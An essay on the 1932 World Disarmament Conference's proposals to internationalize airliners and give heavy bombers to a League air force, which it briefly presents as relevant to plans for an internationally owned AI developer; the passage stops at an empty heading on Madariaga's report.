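# Proposals to internationalize civil aviation at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference, and their bearing on plans for international AI development

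## Aircraft, airlines and disarmament before 1932

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, with about sixty states attending. Most belonged to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had founded to keep the peace, but the United States and the Soviet Union took part as non-members. The aim was a single treaty limiting armies, navies and air forces. In the first week, France proposed that international bodies own and run large airliners, and that the heaviest bombers pass to an air force under League command. Other governments wanted to abolish bombing or all military aviation. The conference adopted none of these proposals. The debate is relevant to current plans for an AI developer owned by several states because governments at Geneva argued at length over whether to place a useful and dangerous technology under international control.

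Much of the argument was about convertibility, which is how quickly and how well a state can turn a civil aircraft into a military one, especially a bomber. A government worried about convertibility could ask for supervision or for a stronger measure, internationalization. Under supervision, national ownership continues, but an international body inspects and enforces rules. Internationalization transfers ownership or operation from states and national companies to an international body.

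### The League and the conference

In Article 8 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, members recognized that peace required cutting national armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety". The League called the conference to act on that promise. Under Article 16, if a member went to war in breach of its obligations, the others had to break off trade and financial relations with it, but the League's Council could only recommend what forces each should send. Brett Holman (2010) notes in *World police for world peace* that members kept full discretion over joining any military action, and that the League never used the mechanism. A government that scrapped its bombers under Article 8 therefore had no firm promise of help under Article 16. France, which feared another German attack, would not disarm on those terms.

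The League set up a Preparatory Commission in 1925, which spent nearly five years on a draft treaty. At the conference itself every delegation sat on the General Commission, the main negotiating body. A smaller Bureau steered the work, and an Air Commission handled the technical side of aviation. Salvador de Madariaga (1932), in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, recorded most of the steps that the air question went through in the first year. In outline, the conference ran like this:

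- February 1932: the conference opens and France presents its plan.
- 17 March 1932: the General Commission passes the resolution that starts the Air Commission's study of civil aviation.
- 22 April 1932: the General Commission tells its technical bodies to determine which weapons are offensive. The Air Commission fails to agree.
- 22 June 1932: President Hoover proposes deep cuts in armaments, including the abolition of bombers.
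- 23 July 1932: the General Commission resolves to prohibit air attack on civilians absolutely, and to abolish all bombing if states can agree on safeguards. One safeguard is an "international regime" for civil aircraft above certain limits.
- 16 March 1933: Britain presents a complete treaty text, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933).
- October 1933: Germany, under Hitler since January, leaves both the conference and the League.
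- June 1934: the General Commission ends its last session without a treaty.

### The "knock-out blow"

German aircraft bombed Britain widely but not heavily during the First World War. Afterwards, a number of British writers argued that in the next war bombers could avoid another bloody stalemate like the Western Front by flying over the armies to attack cities. The bombing would break civilian morale, and the frightened population would force its government to surrender. According to this theory, which became known as the knock-out blow, a surprise attack on London by hundreds or thousands of bombers could defeat Britain within days or weeks, perhaps with millions of casualties. Holman traces the first version to the aviator Claude Grahame-White and the journalist Harry Harper in 1916. Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves, who had represented Britain on air questions at Geneva, popularized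 it in a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922.

People feared the bomber more than other weapons because so many believed that nothing could stop it. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that the sky was too vast for fighters to have a good chance of intercepting bombers, so "the bomber will always get through". He saw no defense except to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

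These predictions were extrapolations. In a memorandum that the League of Nations published in *Enquiries into the Economic, Administrative and Legal Situation of International Air Navigation* (1930), Groves cited a British air minister's statement from about 1926 that one continental power could drop nearly 300 tons of bombs in the first 24 hours of a war, as much as Germany had dropped on England in the whole of the last war, and could keep that up indefinitely. That figure measured tonnage, and nobody had tested whether the people of a large city would give way under such an attack. Groves himself had written in 1922 that past raids were no guide. But the theory could influence policy even if it was wrong, because if the decisive attack might come in the first hours, help that the League took weeks to organize would be useless, and any international force would have to exist already.

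Groves and other mostly conservative writers wanted governments to respond by building an air force to match the strongest one within range, while the left preferred disarmament. Holman describes internationalization as a third way, with support from both camps. Its supporters usually proposed both internationalizing the airlines and creating an international air force. Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, stresses that they hoped an international organization could use the airplane to keep the peace, and did not want to ban it.

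### Why disarmers had to deal with airlines

The further disarmament went, the more airliners mattered as potential weapons. An airliner carrying bombs is a poor weapon while fast fighters and purpose-built bombers exist. If every state scrapped those and kept its airlines, the airliner might be the best striking weapon left, and the country with the largest airline would have the largest bomber force. Groves had made a version of this point in 1922, when Britain's airlines were few and weak beside those on the Continent.

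The French delegation argued in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) that any limit on air forces depended on first preventing the military use of civil aircraft. It added that air forces had to grow just to keep ahead of other countries' civil fleets. Experts disagreed about how good a bomber an airliner would make.

The airlines were tiny by later standards. All the French companies together had 133 pilots in 1929, and very few airlines anywhere could operate without public money. Hans Oppikofer, a law professor at Königsberg who surveyed the regulation of air transport for the League of Nations, considered subsidies the main means by which governments steered the industry. He reported that civil aviation in a dozen countries, including Norway, Turkey and Argentina, still came under a ministry of war, defense or marine, while France, Britain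 and Italy each ran civil and military flying from a single air ministry. Most states registered only aircraft owned by their own nationals, and many also required the chairman and two-thirds of the directors of any company that owned an aircraft to be nationals. Oppikofer attributed these nationality rules to politics, since he found very few practical advantages in them.

A government that paid for an airline could influence its choice of aircraft and routes with war in mind. Because the industry was small and depended on state money, states could also plausibly hand it over to somebody else. Proposing the same for shipping would have been much harder.

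### The German precedent

The victors of 1918 tried to separate civil from military aircraft by rule, an attempt that Groves considered a failure in his memorandum for the League of Nations. Between 1919 and 1922, committees of air experts in Paris, Geneva and Washington each concluded that states could readily convert civil aircraft for war, and that no measure could prevent this without also harming air transport. The Paris committee gave the Allied leaders this advice in January 1919, and they rejected it. The Treaty of Versailles accordingly forbade Germany to have any military or naval air force but allowed it civil aviation.

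Through 1919 and 1920, Allied control commissions kept confiscating aircraft as military that the defeated states claimed were civil. In the autumn of 1920, the Allies' Supreme Council ordered its air advisers to write rules for telling the two apart. The advisers replied that this was impossible, but the Council insisted. After several months of debate, the advisers produced the "Nine Rules", which limited features such as speed, ceiling and load. According to Groves, the rules prevented a German air force but also held back German civil flying. The Allies eventually recognized that the same rules would have classed most of their own aircraft as military. A 1926 agreement in Paris lifted the performance limits on German civil aircraft but kept the ban on military aviation.

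Groves had long campaigned for more spending on civil aviation, and he wanted governments to admit that airliners were potential bombers partly because he expected the admission to bring the airlines more money. Still, his account fits what followed. Germany now had no air force, and its airliners flew more kilometers in 1929 than those of any other European country. Henri Bouché, editor of the Paris journal *L'Aéronautique*, observed in the same League volume that commercial flying had absorbed all of Germany's aeronautical resources. Germany's neighbors could regard its airlines as a military reserve of pilots, mechanics and large aircraft. The ban on air forces applied only to the countries that had lost the war, and the German government demanded "equality of rights", meaning that the same arms rules should bind every state.

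Some restrictions remained even on civil aviation. The *Minutes of the First Session* (1930) of a League of Nations committee on air transport record that Germany was still putting off joining the main air navigation convention until the Allies settled disputes over aerodromes in its demilitarized zone.

### The idea before 1932

Proposals for international control of air power began in fiction. In a 1912 story, Rudyard Kipling imagined a world ruled by an Aerial Board of Control with a monopoly on flying. The first serious political proposal was much more modest and would not have transferred any aircraft to international ownership. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a British Conservative who had helped to create the League, proposed that its members guarantee one another's defense and earmark aircraft from their own air forces to defeat anyone who launched a sudden air attack. Groves called this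 plan the most promising suggestion yet from any League member.

Holman recounts that in 1922 Groves wanted Britain to subsidize airlines in peacetime so that they could form the basis of a huge bomber fleet in war. Groves was one of the best-known authorities on converting civil aircraft to military use, and his recommending it to his own government is unlikely to have reassured other governments.

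Diplomats tried twice to give the League stronger guarantees, with a draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance in 1923 and the Geneva Protocol in 1924. Both failed, and bolder schemes followed. In 1927 Philip Noel Baker, a professor of international relations in London, expanded Cecil's idea by adding skeleton bases from which foreign squadrons could defend a threatened country. The same year, the psychologist William McDougall proposed that all states disband their air forces. A small international air force, the only one left in the world, would enforce the rulings of an international court. Neither scheme dealt much with airlines, though McDougall's would have made them the only possible source of rival bombers.

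Zaidi places the origin of these proposals in Britain, but the idea also had a French advocate before the conference. On 24 December 1928 Henri de Jouvenel, a senator and delegate to the League, urged France to adopt a disarmament program that would outlaw aircraft in war and make commercial aviation international. According to the Auckland Star's *Disarm in the Air* (1928), one senator jeered, "What a splendid speech for our enemies abroad." The short newspaper item does not explain how Jouvenel's scheme would have worked. He made the proposal more than three years before the French government took a version of the idea to Geneva.

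There was also a financial argument for internationalizing aviation. Bouché thought that Europe was wasting its subsidies on competing national lines. In his 1930 study for the League of Nations, he suggested that each country put part of its annual subsidy into a common fund, which a European aviation bank would administer. The fund would equip the main routes and, he added in passing, support an aircraft industry that would no longer be a war industry. He considered the obstacle "neither technical nor economic, but purely political".

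The League of Nations' Air Transport Co-operation Committee, made up mostly of aviation officials from national ministries, took up these questions in July 1930. According to the League's *Report on the First Session* (1930), the committee left the military question to the disarmament negotiators. It praised the existing "pools", agreements under which airlines on the same route coordinate their services and share the proceeds, and recommended more of them. It judged anything closer difficult given the state of law, economics and politics at the time, noting that in most cases existing laws made it impossible for one company to own aircraft registered in different countries. It did commission a study of a main European network, including a possible common fund, and Bouché continued that work in *Economics of Air Transport in Europe*. The French memorandum of 1932 fairly cites the committee's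 later meetings as evidence that air transport needed international cooperation, but the cooperation the committee recommended in 1930 was between national airlines and fell well short of common ownership.

The disarmament negotiators were no bolder. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), which the Preparatory Commission completed that December, limited the number and total horsepower of each state's military airplanes but left the figures blank for the conference to fill in. Under Article 28, governments would not prescribe military features in civil aircraft, and nobody was to prepare such aircraft in peacetime to carry weapons. Governments would not require airlines to hire military-trained staff, and any military personnel or aircraft lent to an airline would count against the country's limits. Governments would also not subsidize lines that existed mainly for military purposes,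 and would encourage economic agreements between airlines of different countries. Article 37 required each state to publish the number and horsepower of its civil aircraft and its public spending on them.

These were promises about how governments would treat their own airlines. The Preparatory Commission acknowledged that Article 28 did not oblige governments to restrict private firms that built or adapted civil aircraft for war. It did not adopt a Soviet amendment that would have prohibited all such adaptation. A Permanent Disarmament Commission would receive the published figures, report on them every year and hear complaints, but the draft gave it no right to inspect airfields or factories.

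Article 28 was based on the opinion of a committee of civil aviation experts that had met in Brussels in 1927. The committee held that civil aircraft would become less and less useful for war if they developed on purely economic lines. Groves thought this quite wrong for airliners, because airlines and bomber squadrons both wanted range, reliability, carrying capacity and speed. If he was right, commercial progress would make airliners more useful for war, and so would a treaty that protected that progress. He proposed counting every airliner as a second-class bomber in its country's air strength and then negotiating reductions in first-class bombers.

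Article 53 of the draft also kept earlier disarmament treaties in force, so Germany would remain under the Versailles ban while other states only accepted limits. Germany entered a reservation. In London, The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1930) granted that the commission had reached agreement, asked "But agreement upon what?" and found the draft an unsatisfactory starting point for the conference. On the airlines, the British delegation had stated that even the mild clause about economic agreements did not commit governments to the complete internationalization of aviation, and had reserved Britain's entire freedom of action on this point.

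## What the French plan of 1932 would have set up

André Tardieu, the French war minister, presented his government's proposals on 5 February 1932, before the general debate began. The Spectator (1932) described them as generally unexpected. The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) has five chapters, and only the first deals with airlines and bombers. The others cover heavy guns and warships, an international force, rules to protect civilians, and the political conditions for the whole plan.

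The February passage on airlines is six short paragraphs long and leaves open how the new international service would work. On 14 April, at the Air Commission's request, the French delegation supplied the longer memorandum on civil air transport that the League of Nations published. It offered this text as a basis for discussion. In six places, including where it should give the voting rules, the memorandum has only the phrase "to be determined".

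### Weight limits

The plan sorted aircraft by unladen weight, which is the weight of the machine when empty. France left three limits blank, x for civil aircraft and y and z for military ones, and wanted the conference to fill them in on expert advice. Seaplanes would have their own figures, and airships would have limits on volume. The rules were:

- Civil aircraft up to x: citizens and companies of any state may own and fly them.
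- Civil aircraft above x: only the international air service may own and fly them.
- Military aircraft up to z: each state keeps its own in all circumstances.
- Military aircraft between z and y: a state may keep them only if it undertakes to put them at the League's disposal for common action under Article 16. The League inspects them permanently.
- Military aircraft above y: states hand them over to the League for an international air force.

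The middle military category addressed a technical problem. In a declaration of June 1932, included in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932), the French delegation argued that nobody could draw a clear line between defensive and offensive aircraft. It said that no airplane above a certain weight was purely defensive, and that in a wide range below that weight, some airplanes threatened civilians and others were indispensable for national defense. The Air Commission had found that several important countries used the same airplanes in both bombing and scouting units. Under the French rule, nobody would have had to classify these airplanes, because a state could keep them as long as the League could call on them.

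The delegation did not explain how x should relate to the two military limits. If the conference had set x higher than y, private citizens could have flown heavier aircraft than any national air force.

The Air Commission agreed unanimously to define unladen weight provisionally as the weight of an airplane with everything necessary for flight, but without crew, fuel, oil, cooling liquid or military equipment. Eighteen delegations, including France, Britain and the United States, thought it was enough to limit this weight, partly because engineers could easily change an airplane's horsepower or wing area. Twenty-one, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, wanted limits on horsepower and wing area as well, since two airplanes of equal unladen weight could lift very different loads. France had already conceded in April that the treaty might also need to limit engine power.

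### A worked example

France had still not put figures on its limits in June. Seven other delegations, including Belgium, Spain and Sweden, suggested figures that month, but they were answering the General Commission's question about which air weapons were the most offensive. They said that almost every airplane above 1,500 to 1,600 kg unladen was offensive in this sense, and that no airplane below 600 kg was if it also had a small engine and small wings. For seaplanes, they raised the upper figure by 300 to 400 kg.

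Suppose, for illustration, that z is 600 kg and that x and y are both 1,600 kg, or 2,000 kg for seaplanes. The weights of real civil aircraft come from the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932), in which governments described their civil aviation. Britain identified its larger commercial aircraft only by lettered type. Argentina described two American types that Pan American's local company flew. The last column of the table shows where a military aircraft of the same weight would go.

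| Aircraft | Empty weight | Capacity | As a civil aircraft | A military aircraft of this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British type A | 8,620 kg | 41 seats, including crew | International service | League air force |
| "Commodore" flying boat | 4,540 kg | 16 to 20 passengers | International service | League air force |
| Sikorsky amphibian | 2,900 kg | 5 passengers, 3 crew | International service | League air force |
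| British type P | 1,720 kg | 6 seats, including crew | International service | League air force |
| British type Q | 1,360 kg | 5 seats, including crew | National or private | National, if pledged to the League |
| British type T | 1,000 kg | 4 seats, including crew | National or private | National, if pledged to the League |

Britain had 48 commercial aircraft that could carry four or more people. On these figures, 40 of them would pass to the international service. (Four of the 40, including the two of type P, are so close to the limit that they would stay British if they were seaplanes, and the British list does not distinguish seaplanes from other aircraft.) With x at 5,000 kg, only 21 of the 48 would pass to the service, and with x at 600 kg all of them would. Depending on how the blanks were filled, France was proposing to internationalize a country's whole airline fleet or fewer than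 half of its larger aircraft.

The choice of military figures matters just as much. If z were 600 kg, the only warplanes free of any pledge would be much lighter than the smallest British four-seater. An air force would have to pledge or surrender nearly all its useful aircraft, so France would presumably have wanted a higher figure.

The British list also supports the complaint that unladen weight was a poor measure. Type J weighed 3,300 kg empty, had 920 horsepower and could lift a useful load of 1,240 kg. Type O weighed 2,860 kg and had 645 horsepower, but could lift 1,780 kg. A limit of 3,000 kg would have internationalized Type J and left Type O in national hands, even though Type O could carry more. Adding a limit on horsepower would not have corrected this, because Type O also had less power.

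### The International Air Transport Unions

Under the April memorandum, only new bodies called International Air Transport Unions, or operating companies to which a Union transferred aircraft, could own civil aircraft above a threshold x. France preferred a single Union for the world but would accept several if each included all the countries in a large part of the globe. All European countries had to belong to the same Union, so France and Germany could not have ended up in rival ones.

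Each Union would have an Assembly representing all its member states, a Council, and a Managing Committee. A new air line would come about roughly as follows:

1. The Council studies the line and drafts a proposal, together with representatives of every country the line would cross. It settles routes and timetables directly with those countries. If a prohibited area lies on the normal route, the country concerned must try to open a passage nearby.
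2. The Assembly takes the final decision.
3. The Council grants the concession to an international operating company, on commercial terms that the Union lays down.
4. The company selects its aircraft, and the Union divides the orders among the factories of the member states.
5. The Managing Committee supervises the company.

The Union would have a legal status that all its members recognized, and it could register aircraft itself. This would remove the legal obstacle to multinational ownership that the League's air transport committee had noted in 1930. The Union would write the airworthiness rules for both national and international civil aircraft, and license the crews of international aircraft. National offices could still carry out the tests.

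Governments would fund the Union. Each would buy the large aircraft on its territory from their owners, by whatever procedure it chose, and hand them to the Union. The Union would count their value toward the country's entrance subscription and might refund any excess. Members would then pay annual subsidies. France expected the total cost to fall because national airlines would no longer duplicate one another's services. The purchase would have been a larger step for some countries than others. In the United States, 32 private companies ran the domestic lines, air transport companies held 561 licensed airplanes, and the government told the League of Nations that it gave airlines no subsidies or loans, only mail contracts and technical help.

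France took more care over the aircraft factories than over most other matters. The Union would share out orders for new aircraft and heavy repairs "equitably", taking account of each country's industrial capacity, and could base the shares on countries' financial contributions. Countries could exchange orders, and any order one declined would go to the rest. This would have made the plan easier for manufacturers to accept. It also meant that every country with an aircraft industry would go on building large airplanes, with workers and tools that could build bombers. France's February proposal had reserved the right "to build and to use" such machines for the international service, but in practice the service would order them rather than build them.

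The rules for colonial lines became stricter between the two documents. Under the February version, a state could create lines to its colonies if it bore the cost when the League asked it to, and if the League approved the number, type and weight of the aircraft. This might have let a colonial power keep a national fleet of large aircraft. Under the April version, the Union would establish such lines at a state's request and give them to the international operating companies. If a line ran at a loss, the state that requested it would cover the deficit. The delegation added that no country could use these lines to rebuild its own air fleet.

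Britain had the most obvious reason to care about this change. Its government planned to spend £551,000 on airline subsidies in 1932–33, before contributions from the dominions and colonies, with £441,000 for the routes to India and South Africa and £110,000 for services in Europe. If the Union had treated the imperial routes as colonial lines, Britain would have kept paying for them but lost ownership of the aircraft. That classification was uncertain because India and South Africa had their own delegations at the conference.

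Pilots and managers would come from all the member states in fair proportions still to be determined. Lower-ranking ground staff could be nationals of the country where they lived.

The memorandum has no rules on who would sit on the Council or how the Council and the Assembly would vote. One vote for each state would have let the small countries outvote the few that had large airlines, while votes based on subsidies or traffic would have let those few run the Union. The leaders of Britain's air service, according to Scovill, feared that France would have an unacceptable degree of influence over internationalized airlines, and the memorandum did nothing to address that fear.

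### Forces for the League

As Holman describes it, an international air force required states to hand command of at least part of their air forces to a supranational body. The French plan applied this most fully to bombers above the limit y. States that owned such bombers when the treaty took effect would transfer them to the League, which would decide where to station them and organize their command.

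The delegation did not explain who would fly these bombers or pay for them. States would promise not to build such aircraft for their own air forces, and no clause allowed the League to order replacements, although the Unions could order new airliners. Read literally, the plan would have left the League with an aging fleet of whatever heavy bombers existed on the day of the treaty.

Aircraft between z and y would stay in their national air forces, and the League could call on them only when it applied Article 16. France proposed the same arrangement for long-range heavy artillery, for capital ships with guns over 8 inches or a displacement over 10,000 tons, and for large submarines. The only weapons it proposed that the League take over outright were aircraft.

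A separate chapter added two forces made up of national contingents. One was a police force to prevent war, which would be permanently available, free to cross borders, and would occupy areas where war threatened. All parties would contribute, and the League would arrange the command and could inspect the contingents. France offered this force a mixed brigade, a light naval division, and a group of reconnaissance and fighter aircraft, but no bombers.

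The other force would help a state that was already under attack. Here the promises depended on where the war was:

| Place of the conflict | What France offered |
|---|---|
| Outside Europe | One mixed brigade, one light naval division and a mixed air group, plus munitions and land-warfare equipment (without personnel) |
| In Europe | One division of all arms, one naval division and a mixed air group, plus munitions and land-warfare equipment (with personnel) |
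| In Europe, with an aggressor bordering France | The same as for Europe, plus further forces that France and the League would agree on in each case |

These promises went well beyond the Council's recommendations under Article 16. In the League of Nations text, states would commit in advance to supplying forces of a definite strength. But each promise would take effect only if the combined forces reached a minimum total, still to be fixed, and if the principal states contributed in fair proportion. These conditions protected France from having to fight for the League alone, but they also allowed one great power to release all the others by contributing too little or nothing.

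### The right to retaliate

France also proposed rules for air warfare that states could adopt unconditionally. The rules prohibited incendiary, gas and bacterial weapons. They also banned air bombing beyond a set distance from the front line, except against air bases in use and long-range gun positions, with similar limits along coasts. A flagrant violation would count as prima facie evidence that the state responsible had gone to war within the meaning of Article 16.

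A state that suffered bombing in breach of these rules could immediately use its whole air force, including the aircraft it had pledged to the League. It had only to notify the League, and it would also be free of its own obligations toward the attacker. (The clause refers to the rules as "Chapter V", although they are in Chapter IV.)

France wanted this because, according to the theory of the knock-out blow, a war might be decided in its first days, and no government would then leave its best bombers idle while the League deliberated. The French delegation called it "inadmissible" for a bombed state to lose the full use of its air strength.

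However, the clause would have let the victim judge for itself whether an illegal attack had taken place, without confirmation from any League body. A government that wanted its pledged bombers back could have invented or exaggerated a raid. Even an honest victim would have withdrawn its aircraft just when the League needed them. The delegation wanted the League to have superior air strength, but the owners of some of its aircraft could have reclaimed them within hours of the first raid.

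The clause also applied only to attacks that broke the bombing rules. An enemy that invaded by land and kept its bombers near the front would not have broken them, so the defender would have had no right under the clause to take back its pledged aircraft. The delegation did not explain whether the defender could use those aircraft anyway until the League called for them.

Germany would have gained nothing from the right to retaliate. France wanted the conference to work from the 1930 draft convention, which left the Versailles ban on German military aviation in force, and the French plan allowed the middle category of aircraft only within the air forces that states were "entitled to possess". Germany, which was entitled to none, would have handed its large airliners to a Union while its neighbors kept at least their lighter warplanes.

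### Requisition and seizure

In February, France proposed to give the League an "exclusive, permanent and inalienable" right to requisition the international airliners, or take them over, for action against an aggressor. Neither this proposal nor the League of Nations memorandum of April specifies which League body would decide to requisition them, or by what majority. The memorandum's preface connects requisition with Article 16 of the Covenant, but its later clause on requisition does not limit the right to cases under that article. Under Article 5, most decisions of the League's Council had to be unanimous. If that rule had applied, a single government on the Council could have stopped the League from requisitioning the airliners.

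France was aware of the problem, since it listed "guarantees as to the rapidity of the decision" among its political conditions. It reserved the right to make concrete proposals on this later.

Even with a quick decision, the plan had practical gaps. The pilots would have come from many countries, and no clause obliged them to fly in a war, which might have been against their own country. France argued that adding weapons was enough to turn a civil aircraft into a military one, but it did not propose that the League stock bombs and bomb racks for the airliners. It also did not specify whether the League would use the airliners as bombers or as transports. Without such arrangements, requisitioning the airliners would mainly have kept them from an aggressor.

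For that purpose, the League had to reach the aircraft before the aggressor did. The members of the Unions would promise not to requisition or capture international aircraft, and to help the League take them over. But a government about to break the Covenant by going to war was unlikely to keep a lesser promise about airliners, and the plan had little else to stop it from seizing the aircraft on its soil. The airfields would remain the property of the states, and many of the ground staff would be local nationals. An aggressor would have had every international airliner that was on its territory when the war began. France did not propose League guards at the airfields or a cap on the number of aircraft in any one country.

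This is a serious weakness, but the Unions could have made seizure less rewarding. A government could not have paid a national airline to fly more large aircraft than its traffic needed. It would also have been harder for a government to get military features designed into the aircraft, because the Union would have controlled the program of models and the certificates of airworthiness. Because the pilots would have come from many countries, a state that seized the aircraft might have lacked crews who knew them. Internationalization would therefore have protected better against years of covert preparation than against sudden seizure.

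The League's bombers would also have had to be stationed on some state's territory, but the February text's ban on seizure covers only the civil service. A state hosting a League bomber base could have seized aircraft far more dangerous than any airliner, opposed only by whatever crews and guards the League had managed to recruit.

### The political conditions

France presented the internationalization of airlines as the "necessary condition" for limiting bombers. But its delegation wrote that all the proposals would be "ineffective and even unthinkable" without a further set of political measures.

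One of these measures was compulsory arbitration, under which states would have to submit their disputes to a third party and accept the ruling. Another was a definition of the aggressor, which the plan needed because the League could not call on the pledged aircraft or send help to a victim until it had decided which side was the attacker. France also wanted international law to define more precisely the powers of the authority commanding the force, and international control over how states carried out every arms agreement. Together, these measures would have rewritten much of the League's security system before any state gave up its bombers.

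No other delegation made all of France's proposals. On 25 February the conference secretariat indexed the proposals that 33 delegations had made in the general discussion, and the League of Nations printed the index. Ten of them had raised creating an international force. Only Denmark, Haiti and Portugal joined France in making proposals on arbitration, and only Belgium, Haiti and Romania joined it on defining the aggressor. France alone proposed placing war material at the League's disposal. The index recorded only what delegations chose to propose, so it may understate how many would have accepted France's proposals, but it lists no other great power under any of these subjects.

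Article 16 did not bind non-members such as the United States and the Soviet Union, so France specified in a footnote that if such states joined the treaty, the aircraft would be at the disposal of an "international authority" that the parties would set up to secure their cooperation. That authority would have needed its own rules for deciding who the aggressor was and when to act.

The delegation also described the plan's effect on sovereignty quite differently in February and April. In February it asked governments to choose between a League with executive authority and one "paralysed by the uncompromising attitude of national sovereignty". In April it assured them that internationalizing the airlines did not affect their essential sovereign rights and that all the difficulties "can easily be surmounted". The April claim is defensible for the Unions alone, because they resembled a very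 ambitious version of existing air conventions. It is much harder to defend for the whole plan, under which the League could requisition the airliners, command heavy bombers and send troops across borders.

The last condition was that no state would have to carry out its undertakings until all the contracting parties had ratified the treaty, because the organization had to be general. With about sixty states at the conference, a single parliament could have held up everything. A state that refused to sign could not have blocked the treaty this way, since it would not have been a contracting party, but it also would not have been bound by the weight limits.

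The Spectator's *M. Tardieu Stiffens* (1932) reported in March that Tardieu, by then prime minister, had told a committee of the French Chamber that he would agree to reduce French arms only on the basis of the plan. The plan's conditions were so demanding that some people doubted France was serious about it. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) found that Louis Aubert, one of the plan's drafters, privately called its central idea of common action "unreal". By November the French government had given up on a single scheme for everyone. It wrote in a new plan, published that month by the League of Nations (1932), that trying to solve every problem at once through "a plan of universal application" would be vain.

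## Rival proposals to ban bombing or abolish military aviation

Tardieu's plan would have left most states with some military aircraft, but several other delegations wanted to abolish military aviation entirely. On 9 March 1932 the conference secretariat sorted the opening proposals by subject in the League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932). It listed Denmark, Germany, the Hejaz (now part of Saudi Arabia), Hungary, Spain and Sweden as supporting abolition. Turkey also belonged on this list, but the secretariat recorded only its wish to reduce all air forces to an equal size. Six more delegations, including Italy, Belgium and China, wanted to abolish bombers, and the Netherlands wanted to ban bombing. Britain proposed a "practical examination of the whole problem".

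These proposals differed in how much military aviation they would have removed and how much control of airlines they required in return. In principle, the proposals that removed more military aviation should have required more control of airlines, because airliners matter more as weapons once states have given up their fighters. The proposals followed this pattern only loosely.

| Proposal | Military aviation | Airlines |
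|---|---|---|
| Spain, February 1932 | Abolish all of it | Internationalization |
| Germany, February 1932 | Abolish all of it | National ownership, with bans on military fittings, training and contacts |
| Hoover, June 1932 | Abolish bombers and bombing | Not mentioned |
| General Commission, July 1932 | Abolish bombing; limit aircraft by number and characteristics | An undefined "international regime" for aircraft above certain limits |
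| France, 14 November 1932 | Abolish bombing; transfer bombers to the League | A European union to manage public air transport |
| Britain, 17 November 1932 | Limit the weight of aircraft | A study of whether international control was practicable |
| Britain, January 1933 | Limit weight and numbers; study full abolition | "Effective international control", for a committee to study |
| Britain, March 1933 | Ban bombing except for police purposes; limit weight and numbers; study full abolition | National ownership, with an international register and inspection |

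### The opening proposals

Spain's proposal on aviation is a single line in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932): "Complete abolition of military aviation; internationalisation of civil aviation." It combined the most drastic disarmament with the strongest control, but Spain did not explain who would own or run the airlines. France described those arrangements in April, for a plan that let states keep their air forces.

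Denmark and Sweden also wanted to abolish military aviation, but they would have accepted either internationalization or strict international control of civil flying. Switzerland, which wanted to abolish only bombers, asked only for control. Some of the strongest supporters of disarmament were therefore willing to accept the weaker measure from the first weeks of the conference. The secretariat listed nothing on civil aviation from Hungary or the Hejaz, and Turkey's proposals do not mention it.

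Germany's text was much more detailed. It would have required states to destroy their air forces and give up dropping bombs "without any exception". It would have banned building or importing aircraft with armor, gunsights or fittings for weapons. It would also have banned military flying lessons and barred soldiers and sailors from learning to fly, even as civil pilots. Military authorities would have had no dealings with civil aviation for military purposes. Germany also wanted a control procedure that applied equally to all countries, but it did not propose to remove any airline from national control.

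These rules would have extended to everyone the ban that the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany, and the German delegation warned that its government would accept no convention that bound Germany differently from other states. Equal treatment was a reasonable request, but in the air it would have required no sacrifice from Germany, which had no air force to destroy and ran the busiest airlines in Europe. Its neighbors would have scrapped their fighters and bombers and relied on inspection to ensure that German airliners stayed civil, which gave France an obvious reason to demand more.

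The Soviet Union, which elsewhere argued for very deep disarmament, proposed cutting air forces by up to half, with larger cuts for the larger forces. It also proposed limiting military airplanes to 600 horsepower and, like Germany, banning the arming of civil aircraft.

The secretariat wrote next to the proposals to abolish military aviation or internationalize airlines that the Air Commission should take them up once the General Commission had decided on the principle. The General Commission did not adopt any principle on civil aircraft until July.

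### Hoover's plan and the July resolution

President Hoover's proposals of 22 June covered all armaments, but they dealt very briefly with air forces and did not mention civil aircraft. He wanted to abolish all bombers and ban all bombing. The American delegation estimated that the United States would give up about 300 bombers.

The omission is more defensible than it looks, since states would have kept their fighters under his plan. A more immediate difficulty was deciding which aircraft were bombers, since the Air Commission had just failed to agree on which air weapons were offensive. Davies notes that Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union supported the plan, but the French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, could not accept it because it offered France no new guarantee of security.

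Britain replied on 7 July, offering to prohibit attacks on civilians entirely and all other bombing "save within limits" that a convention would define. It also offered to restrict the number and unladen weight of military aircraft, with exceptions for troop-carriers and flying boats. The government explained that it depended on aircraft more than any other power to police undeveloped regions. The air section of the reply does not mention airlines. A state could break Britain's proposed limits on bombing much faster than it could rebuild a bomber fleet abolished under Hoover's plan.

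The General Commission's resolution of 23 July praised Hoover but was closer to the British reply. In the League of Nations text, the section on air forces contains two rules. The first prohibits air attack on civilians absolutely. The second abolishes all bombing between the parties, "subject to agreement" on measures to make the rule effective. The measures were to include:

- limits on the number and characteristics of military aircraft;
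- regulation and full publicity for civil aircraft;
- an international regime for civil aircraft that exceeded specified limits, "such as to prevent effectively the misuse of such civil aircraft".

The resolution matters because it made the ban on bombing conditional on governments agreeing on a regime for airliners. France had argued since February that states could not safely limit bombers while airliners remained in national hands, and the conference now accepted a version of that argument. The resolution did not abolish bombers as a type, let alone air forces.

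The phrase "international regime" obscured a large disagreement. France could take it to mean its Unions, while a government that disliked the Unions could take it to mean inspectors. The text also exempts "certain regions where such a regime is not suitable" without naming any, so a broad reading could have exempted whole empires.

The conference also made a procedural mistake. It recorded its conclusions on air forces among the points already agreed, and asked the Bureau to draft articles from those points. It then listed the subjects to examine in detail during the recess, including manpower, spending, the arms trade and navies. Civil aviation was not on the list, although the main condition for the ban on bombing was still undefined.

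### Madariaga's report

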